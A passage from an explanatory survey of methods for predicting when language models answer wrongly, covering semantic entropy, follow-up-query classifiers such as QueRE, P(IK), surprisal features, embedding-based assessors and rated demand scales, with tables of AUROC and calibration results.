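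Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. A Llama 2 model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as two different meanings, so it reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

Later results for semantic entropy have been weaker, though it has still done better than most other methods. When *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded answers with a language model instead of by word overlap, the average AUROC of semantic entropy on Mistral 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.71, while that of a simple token-probability measure fell from 0.74 to 0.57. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.76. But when the prompt included five examples, the token-probability measure, which needs only the original answer, did slightly better on Llama (0.78 against 0.77). Simple measures based on answer length also matched or beat more elaborate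 methods in many cases. Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for error detectors, includes it.

Sampling ten times means generating ten extra answers to every question. The answers also form 45 pairs, and each pair may need comparing in both directions, although Kuhn and colleagues point out that this takes little compute relative to the sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with Bayesian statistics and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, which would cut ten samples to about six.

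### Mistakes that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so the model may give a different answer if sampled again. They state that the method doesn't cover cases where a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They counted these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that resampling can't expose.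 The count depends on how the answers are sampled, and Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The definition nearly guarantees this failure, because the test includes only errors that showed no variation. Values fall below 0.5 because right answers vary a little more than these errors do. The drop in P(True) from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75 is more informative, because P(True) doesn't rely on agreement. A model that keeps repeating a mistake is also more likely to endorse it when asked. Other models often don't share the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions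 where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

A related problem affects long answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models write long factual replies and checked their claims against the web. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in a run, and were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating its first mistake as context and continuing confidently from there. The entropy figures are averages over false claims only, so they don't show how much AUROC is lost.

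### Fifty follow-up questions

Instead of repeating the original question, one can ask the model about its answer. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, do this about 50 times and let a classifier work out what the replies mean. They call the method QueRE. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a follow-up question $q_j$, the feature is the probability that the model's next word is "yes":

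$$z_j=P(\text{yes}\mid x\oplus a\oplus q_j)$$

The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are rescaled to total 1. Each follow-up question goes to the model separately, so all of them can run in parallel. A logistic regression then turns the features into a confidence:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\dots+\beta_dz_d)}}$$

Sam and colleagues fitted the weights $\beta$ on up to 5,000 graded answers per dataset, or 1,000 for the GPT models and the largest Llama model. They also added a few direct signals, such as the model's reply when asked beforehand whether it would answer correctly. They gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in fitting, so the output must be adjusted for the model's accuracy to give the probability that an answer is correct. For a model that is right 80% of the time, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a probability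 of about 0.8.

If the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, one can sample $k$ replies to each follow-up question and use the share of "yes" replies as an estimate. If the true probability is 0.7 and $k$ is 10, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or about 0.14. Sam and colleagues prove that with $n$ graded answers the fitted weights approach the ideal ones at a rate of $1/\sqrt n+\sqrt n/k$, so $k$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt n$ for them to converge. In a test with GPT-3.5, sampling lowered AUROC by less than 2 points. It also multiplies the number of calls, so 50 questions with ten samples each require 500 one-word replies for every answer judged.

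The tests covered nine datasets: two of short factual questions (Natural Questions and SQuAD), five with fixed options, one of mathematics (GSM8K) and one of programming (CodeContests). The table shows some of the AUROC figures. "One question" means using only the reply to "Do you think your answer is correct?", a method close to P(True).

| Dataset | Target model | QueRE | Semantic entropy | Self-consistency | One question |
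|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 70B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

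QueRE did extremely well on factual questions with the Llama models, and it clearly outperformed the alternatives on mathematics and code with GPT-4o mini. On factual questions with GPT-4o mini, it did no better than counting votes. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, it scored between 0.53 and 0.62 for every model.

The rival methods may be better than they look in this comparison. Semantic entropy scored 0.52 on SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, but 0.71 with the similar Llama 3.1 8B in *The Illusion of Progress*. Sam and colleagues counted a SQuAD answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a correct fact in a different form was marked wrong. Semantic entropy ignores form by design, but a classifier trained on those marks can learn to predict which answers will fail because of their form. On CodeContests, self-consistency probably scored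 0.50 because ten programs hardly ever have identical text, so each program usually gets only one vote.

QueRE was also faster. On SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, all the follow-up questions together took 0.89 seconds per answer, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Each follow-up reply is a single word, while semantic entropy needs ten full answers.

### Why irrelevant questions help

The researchers wrote nine of the follow-up questions, which are about the answer, such as whether the model is sure of it or could explain it. GPT-4o wrote the other forty, and many of those are unrelated to the answer, such as whether the model can generate poetry, needs an internet connection or uses encryption.

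The classifier can work as long as the probability of "yes" differs, on average, between right and wrong answers, even if the replies themselves are false. That probability depends on all the preceding text, including the original question and the answer, so it can reflect whatever distinguishes the questions a model gets wrong, which may be the topic, the length of the answer or real uncertainty. If "yes" to the poetry question is slightly less likely after wrong answers, the classifier can use that difference even though nobody knows what it means.

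Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each feature is normally distributed among right answers and among wrong answers, and its average differs by 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. One such feature has an AUROC of 0.58, and fifty independent ones would together reach 0.93. The information in real replies overlaps heavily, so the gain is smaller. Sam and colleagues found that each additional question helped less than the one before.

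Replacing QueRE's follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as a line about wind whispering through an ancient forest, usually worked less well but still provided useful information. It is therefore hard to treat QueRE's success as evidence that models can assess their own correctness. QueRE takes its features from the target model, but it learns how they relate to correctness from graded answers. The features also reflect much besides correctness, since a classifier using them could tell GPT-4o mini from three other models almost perfectly.

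### Does QueRE carry over?

If the classifier relies on accidental traces, it should do worse when the questions or the model change. Sam and colleagues tested this by training it on one dataset or model and applying it to another without any new graded answers. The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset and model.

| Trained on → tested on | QueRE | One question | QueRE without transfer |
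|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions (Llama 3 70B) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD (Llama 3 70B) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 3B → 8B (SQuAD) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B (SQuAD) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

QueRE's AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.11 in each case, but it still beat the other methods. Classifiers trained on the model's activations fell to chance when the dataset changed. In the second row, however, QueRE used about 50 questions and a trained classifier to gain only 0.01 over asking whether the answer was correct. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so these results provide little evidence about a move from trivia to, say, programming. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the confidence values stay calibrated.

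### Combining different signals

A classifier can also combine several kinds of signal. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule and people review the doubtful cases. The model answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", the last for cases that the rules don't clearly cover. The predictor uses the probabilities of these labels, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose an inconclusive label. If it did, the researchers ask again and require a yes or no, so that they have a decision to grade. A linear model fitted to graded decisions combines the signals, and a recalibration step turns its output into a probability.

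On a set of English texts, the combination raised the AUROC for GPT-4o mini from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93. It added almost nothing for GPT-4o, whose label probabilities alone reached 0.90. On short videos, GPT-4o mini improved from 0.84 to 0.89, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so differences of this size are uncertain. Removing the label probabilities usually worsened results the most, and removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Bachar and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each dataset, so their results don't show whether a predictor fitted on one dataset works on the other.

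They also estimated how much money the predictor would save. By their formula, errors and reviews for GPT-4o mini on the text dataset cost $38 with the combined predictor, $132 with the best single signal, and $127 if the company trusts every decision. But the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the undetected errors and then also subtracts its cost. If each saving is counted once, the reported figures imply a cost of about $230 for the best single signal and $127 for the combination, which is no cheaper than trusting every decision. A review costs 64% as much as an error here, so it saves money only when a decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and about 64% of the decisions the combined predictor sent for review were wrong.

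## Can success be predicted before the model answers?

An assessor needs neither repeated answers nor follow-up questions, because it works from the question alone. José Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed introduced assessors in 2022, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recount. To build one, a researcher runs the target model on a set of questions, marks the answers, and fits a classifier $h$ that minimizes

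$$\sum_i \ell\bigl(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ turns the question $x_i$ into a list of numbers, $h$ turns those numbers into a probability, $y_i$ is the mark, and $\ell$ is a penalty for bad predictions. The questions must not come from the target model's own training data, because a model that has memorized the answers looks more reliable than it is.

People are bad at predicting whether a model will answer correctly. In Nicholas Carlini's 2024 forecasting challenge, they did only slightly better than chance for GPT-4. Classifiers can do better, but how much better and on which questions depends mostly on the choice of $f$.

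### P(IK): the target model as its own assessor

Kadavath and colleagues took $f$ from the target model itself. They added an extra output to the model, which reads its activations at the last token of the question and gives one number, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and marked them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The training loss for that question is

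$$-20\ln p-10\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=20/30$, so the training pushes P(IK) toward the model's actual success rate on the question. They trained the whole model along with the new output.

P(IK) measures a success rate, not knowledge in the usual sense. When asked for any composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random from that range will be right about three quarters of the time.

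When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions, it was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They then tried it on other tasks, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and passages with a missing last word. GSM8K's mathematics problems were new to both versions. These are the results for the model with 52 billion parameters:

| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
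|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic, so most of its error came from its confidence values. On the passages, it gave low confidence to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Larger models discriminated better on new tasks, but their calibration remained poor, and P(IK) was mostly too low. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but made the predictor overconfident.

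P(IK) also changed sensibly with information in the prompt, although its training data contained only bare questions. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. On GSM8K, longer hints generally raised P(IK), and hints copied from other problems lowered it. Wrong hints also raised it, though less than good ones did.

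P(IK) contains some information about what the particular model can do, beyond how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. General difficulty can't explain why each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences were only about six percentage points.

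A second experiment gave a mixed result. The researchers trained both A and B to predict A's successes, and then both to predict B's. Both models had an AUROC of 0.863 on A's successes. On B's successes, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. Using a model to predict its own successes, instead of using the other model, therefore improved AUROC by at most 0.026.

### Surprising words in the question

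P(IK) requires access to a model's weights and a training run. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, use something simpler, the probabilities that the target model assigns to the tokens of the question. The surprisal of a token $w_i$ is

$$s_i=-\log_2 P(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. People read more slowly where surprisal is high. Mi and colleagues reasoned that high surprisal might also show where a language model is likely to misread a sentence.

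They tested this on five datasets that ask whether an expression is literal or figurative. The expressions are idioms, metaphors and metonyms, such as "Washington" for the US government. For each token they computed four measures:

- the surprisal
- the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token
- a version of surprisal with a penalty when the model spreads its probability over many tokens
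- how much the token helps the model predict the following one

The averages and maximums over the sentence give eight features, from which a logistic regression or a small neural network estimates the probability of error. A second set of features covers only the figurative expression and the words around it. For example, once an idiom begins, its remaining words should become easier to predict, so surprisal should fall from word to word.

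Simple summaries such as average log probability often failed to catch any errors. On the idiom and metaphor datasets, they had an F1 score of 0 for several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are errors with the share of errors flagged, so a score of 0 means the classifier caught none. The eight sentence features did better on every dataset and for every model family, with especially large gains for models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For larger models, the features of the expression itself helped more.

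Those features require someone to mark where the expression is, as in these datasets but not in ordinary questions. F1 also depends on the error rate and the chosen threshold, so these results can't be compared directly with AUROC figures. Distinguishing literal from figurative language is also a narrow task. A strange phrase may well explain an error there, but a hard mathematics problem can have entirely predictable wording.

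### Assessors built on text embeddings

An outside assessor uses nothing from inside the target model. The usual choice for $f$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues combined four text representations, ranging from word counts to a modern OpenAI embedding model, with three classifiers. With 41 target models, this gave 4 × 3 × 41 = 492 model-assessor pairs, with all assessors fitted on MMLU-Pro.

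Most of the assessors had little predictive power. Even on new questions from MMLU-Pro, most pairs scored close to chance, and only a few were clearly better, with an AUROC near 0.7. The best Winkler's scores were near 0.15, only a little above the score of 0 that a constant predictor gets. None of the four representations was consistently best.

Accurate models were easier to predict. Every assessor with a high AUROC was predicting an accurate model, although not every accurate model had a good assessor. For the weak models, all the assessors had Winkler's scores below 0, and OpenAI embeddings did worse than word counts. For the strong models, OpenAI embeddings worked best. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the assessors of weak models were fitting chance patterns in the training data. Perhaps there was little else to find, since a weak model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions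 are often lucky guesses.

The predictably valid region is the share of questions one can accept while staying within an error tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the region was large for the best pairs of target model and assessor, but the best target model was already right 75% of the time, so its assessor had few errors to remove. At 10% the region shrank drastically, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance.

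On the unfamiliar problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the results were worse, especially for calibration. The pairs that led on MMLU-Pro were not the ones that led here. (Results for the three GPT-4o versions were available only on MMLU-Pro, so part of the change at the top reflects missing models.)

At the 20% tolerance, the best pair was a version of GPT-4o with an assessor using OpenAI embeddings. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined this assessor's five most confident wrong predictions in each direction. Where it predicted success and GPT-4o failed, the questions were short and often looked easy. Where it predicted failure and GPT-4o succeeded, they were very long, and many were about law or engineering. They attribute these errors to GPT-4o and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. A simpler explanation that also fits the examples is that the assessor may have mostly learned that GPT-4o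 does worse on long questions and in certain subjects. That would be enough to produce a moderate AUROC on the same exam but would help little on a different one.

### Placing a new model with 100 questions

An assessor for one model is of little use for the next, and developers replace their models often. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid collecting a large graded record for each new model. They gave the new model only about 100 reference questions and used its marks on them as a description of the model. A single assessor, fitted to the records of many earlier models, then receives this description along with the new question:

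$$\hat p=h\bigl(g(m),f(x)\bigr),\qquad g(m)=(y_1,\dots,y_{100})$$

The most successful $f$ was often the similarity between the embeddings of the new question and each reference question. The assessor can then learn, for instance, that a model that failed reference question 17 will probably fail similar questions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this on two collections. One was part of the HELM-Lite benchmark, with 4,285 questions and 30 models from various companies. The other was their own collection of 22 reasoning datasets, with 37,529 questions and 14 OpenAI models. They made the test difficult by choosing new models unlike the earlier ones. In the first collection, the new models were from Anthropic and Meta, which had made none of the earlier models. In the second, they were the four versions of GPT-4.

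On new questions from the same sources, the shared assessor did only slightly worse than one fitted to all of the new model's graded answers, of which there were 3,000 in the first collection and more than 26,000 in the second. Using more than about 100 reference questions did not improve results further. Randomly chosen reference questions generally did as well as those chosen by methods that group similar questions or estimate their difficulty.

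The researchers then held out whole groups of datasets, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. No method was consistently best, and all of them did poorly on several groups. In some cases an assessor that ignored the new model's 100 marks did better than one that used them. Even an assessor with the new model's full record did poorly on some of the held-out groups, so a lack of graded answers can't fully explain the poor results. One version with random reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4 on arithmetic, which is worse than guessing.

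Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard, or the models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks. One of their results supports the first explanation. OpenAI's embeddings were usually the best on questions from familiar sources, but on held-out groups they often did worse than Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013. Richer embeddings contain more patterns specific to the datasets in the record, and these patterns can mislead the assessor on other datasets.

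### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced embeddings with ratings of what a question requires. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a four-option question gets 75.

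| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive demands (11) | attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge demands (5) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
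| Other demands (2) | atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere; volume, or how long a competent person would need |
| Not a demand | unguessability |

Atypicality is included because a model may have memorized a familiar question. Volume covers questions that are hard only because they combine many easy parts. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time.

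The researchers tied the levels to human performance so that a 4 in logic would be comparable with a 4 in chemistry. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For the knowledge demands, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The instructions for each scale describe every level and give three example questions for it. GPT-4o receives these instructions and the question, reasons step by step, and gives the question's level as a whole number.

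The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, among them MMLU-Pro, law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculation and reasoning about time. Zhou and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each task and removed those that seemed subjective, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This left 16,108 questions, with 289,944 demand ratings in total. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions, from the small Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to o1, which got 84% right. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers. In a sample of 100 grades checked by hand, 98 were correct.

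### From ratings to ability curves

The ratings make it possible to describe a model by the level of demand it can handle. Most questions have several demands at once, so a model may fail a question with an easy logical step because it lacks the chemistry. To study one demand at level $l$, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions that have level $l$ on that demand and no higher level on any other. They compute the model's accuracy at each level and fit a logistic curve:

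$$P(\text{right}\mid l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(l-a)}}$$

The parameter $s$ sets how steeply success falls, and $a$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. They define the ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is

$$\int_0^\infty\frac{dl}{1+e^{\,s(l-a)}}=\frac1s\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,sa}\bigr)$$

This is almost exactly $a$ when $sa$ is large. Llama 3.1 405B's estimated ability for knowledge of natural sciences is 4.3, based on the 3,785 questions that passed the filter.

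Unlike accuracy, an ability does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. The Llama model got 62% of those questions right. If a benchmark included 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the model's overall accuracy would fall below 40%, but its accuracy at each level, and therefore the curve, would stay the same. Abilities also differ within a model, which a single overall score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information.

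One can predict success directly by comparing abilities with demands. Zhou and colleagues convert each difference between an ability $a_i$ and a demand $d_i$ into a number between 0 and 1, using $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and combine the results with the chance $u$ of guessing correctly:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r+u^r\right)\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r=1$ this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of $r$ give more weight to the weakest component. Suppose a model has four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model falls two levels short on the second, so, leaving guessing aside, we should expect it to fail. The four components are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their average is 0.67, and with $r=0.25$, the best of the three values tested, the result is 0.57. The shortfall lowers the result, but not nearly enough to predict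 failure.

It still orders questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o, but its ECE was 0.129. The main method therefore replaces the formula and the ability curves with a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It fits one forest to each model's graded record, using the 19 numbers as inputs. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC to 0.882 and lowered its ECE to 0.014.

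### How well do rated demands carry over?

Zhou and colleagues compared their classifier with two assessors that work from the text. One was a random forest on averaged word vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to predict success from the full question. They tested all three on unseen questions from the training tasks, on unseen tasks, and on unseen benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 target models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

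| | Rated demands | Trained Llama | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| AUROC, held-out tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| AUROC, held-out benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |
| ECE, same tasks | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ECE, held-out tasks | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.047 |
| ECE, held-out benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama ranks questions as well as the ratings do. The ratings' advantage in ranking grows as the test data differs more from the training data, and they are much better calibrated throughout. On held-out benchmarks, the GloVe assessor does worse than guessing on average, and for GPT-4o it scores 0.398.

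The AUROC of 0.839 is much higher than PredictaBoard's best results of about 0.7, but the two tests aren't equally hard. PredictaBoard used a single exam, while Zhou and colleagues mixed 63 tasks of very different difficulty, so a predictor could score well on their test just by recognizing the task. Suppose half the questions come from a task where the model is right 90% of the time and half from one where it is right 30% of the time. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for the first task and 0.3 for the second ignores everything about a question except its task, yet it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. The averages in the table don't distinguish recognizing the task from telling hard and easy questions apart within it. An ECE computed over many benchmarks can also hide calibration errors that cancel out between them.

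The results are also weaker for reasoning models, the kind now in use. The AUROC for rated demands was 0.03 to 0.09 lower on held-out benchmarks than on familiar tasks for the nine ordinary models, and 0.08 to 0.14 lower for the six reasoning models. On the held-out benchmarks, it was 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest the benchmarks contain too few very hard questions, since the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than o1, so this problem has probably grown.

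### Why would ratings transfer better than text?

An embedding mostly encodes a question's topic and wording. Suppose a record contains easy biology questions and hard physics questions. An assessor trained on embeddings can learn that words about cells predict success and words about forces predict failure. If a new benchmark has hard biology and easy physics questions, that rule will be wrong more often than right, which is one way for AUROC to fall below 0.5. A classifier trained on ratings doesn't use the words. It can learn that success becomes rare when the logical demand reaches 4, a rule that may hold in biology as well as physics. It also takes only 19 numbers as input, so it is less likely to fit accidental patterns.

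Zhou and colleagues tested how many of the 19 numbers the classifier needs. The six most useful were knowing the limits of one's knowledge, unguessability, formal sciences, forming concepts, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. These six alone gave an AUROC of 0.742 on held-out benchmarks, almost the same as all 19. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which reveal little about the skills a question requires, gave 0.644 on held-out benchmarks and 0.742 on familiar tasks. A good part of the classifier's apparent insight into a model's abilities can therefore come from a question's format, length and familiarity. But without those three numbers, the classifier still reached 0.731 on held-out benchmarks.

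Pooling the records of all 15 models, with a label for each model, didn't help (0.735). A plain logistic regression on the 19 numbers scored 0.710, somewhat worse than the random forest, so combinations of demands matter to some extent.

Part of the advantage may come from GPT-4o's greater knowledge rather than from abstraction. GPT-4o produces the ratings and reasons about every question before scoring it, while the other assessors are a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of fixed word vectors (GloVe). A fairer test would ask GPT-4o for a single difficulty score and measure how much the other 18 numbers add. A modern embedding model would also be a stronger comparison than GloVe, but it might not close the gap, since OpenAI's embeddings did poorly on held-out datasets in the 2024 experiments.

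Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage would remove most of the remaining loss on new benchmarks. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways no other benchmark does (their example is the chemistry set), so holding one out leaves the classifier with no similar cases to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, the ratings would transfer to new subjects only when the classifier has already seen a similar combination of demands.

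### What depends on the model that does the rating?

Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 questions for each of the 18 demands. Three people rated each question, and the group discussed large disagreements until it reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75, for applied sciences, to 0.94. The raters' agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o therefore applies the scales about as consistently as people do, at least when those people helped develop the method.

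The check is least convincing for the hardest questions. The raters reported that some questions were beyond their expertise, and a rater who can't see how to solve a problem may also misjudge what it requires. GPT-4o has the same limitation, because it rates olympiad problems that it often can't solve, and the target models may be much stronger than it is.

GPT-4o also influenced which questions stayed in the test. Zhou and colleagues had it judge whether each reference answer was accurate, and removed the questions where it was sure the answer was wrong. When a person reviewed 50 of these judgments, 32% were clearly right, 6% were clearly wrong, and the reviewer couldn't decide on the other 62%. Some of the removed questions may therefore have had correct reference answers that GPT-4o confidently rejected. Those errors would be the hardest for an assessor to predict for GPT-4o. Their removal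 may partly explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, both with the ratings and with each of the two rival assessors.

Rating also takes a lot of computation. Fitting the random forest takes four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained Llama, but GPT-4o has to produce 18 separate chains of reasoning about each new question before the forest can assess it. For a short question, that can easily take more computation than having the target model answer and then checking the result. The ratings make more sense when many target models get the same questions, because GPT-4o rates each question only once.

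Replacing GPT-4o with a better rater would require rating all 16,108 questions again and refitting the classifiers, though the target models' graded answers would remain usable. If the new rater gave a 3 where GPT-4o gave a 4, a classifier fitted to the old ratings would predict too many successes. The scales also need extending, because level 5 now covers everything from a graduate exam question to an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of instructions that would divide the questions now at level 5 into levels 5 to 10.

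## What does training on graded answers teach a predictor?

Rated demands and text embeddings describe a question without using the target model's computations. Anyone who has the model's weights can instead use graded answers to train a predictor on those computations, in three main ways. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input while the model's weights stay fixed. Light fine-tuning changes the model slightly so that it judges answers better. Reinforcement learning trains the model that answers the questions to also state its confidence accurately.

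### Probes and light fine-tuning

Kapoor and colleagues compared probes and fine-tuning on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) and their chat versions. They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets covering subjects including science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. Each model answered the questions, and its graded answers became the training data. They tested both methods on MMLU, first with the answer options and then without them, which required the model to write its own answer.

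They trained three predictors, all of which receive the question and the proposed answer:

- Probe: a small neural network reads the activations of the frozen model's last layer.
- LoRA: the same network reads the activations, but training also adjusts the model through low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
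- LoRA + Prompt: the adapted model reads a question about whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence is the probability of "ii", so this is P(True) with training.

The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but not on open answers, where good results required changing the model itself, preferably with the prompt. Among the untrained methods, grouping ten sampled answers by meaning gave good calibration but weak discrimination, while stated confidence discriminated fairly well but was poorly calibrated.

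The predictors needed only about 1,000 graded answers to beat the simpler methods, and training on that many worked almost as well as training on 20,000. More data kept improving both calibration and discrimination, but by less after about 5,000 examples.

Calibration depended heavily on a regularization term, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It measures how much the adapted model's token probabilities for the answer, $q$, differ from the original ones, $p_0$:

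$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_0+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It therefore corrected the level of confidence much more than the ordering of answers. Overfitting is a likely reason, since training went through the examples about 16 times, and a model that has memorized the grades will be overconfident on new questions.

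### Does the predictor judge the answer or the topic?

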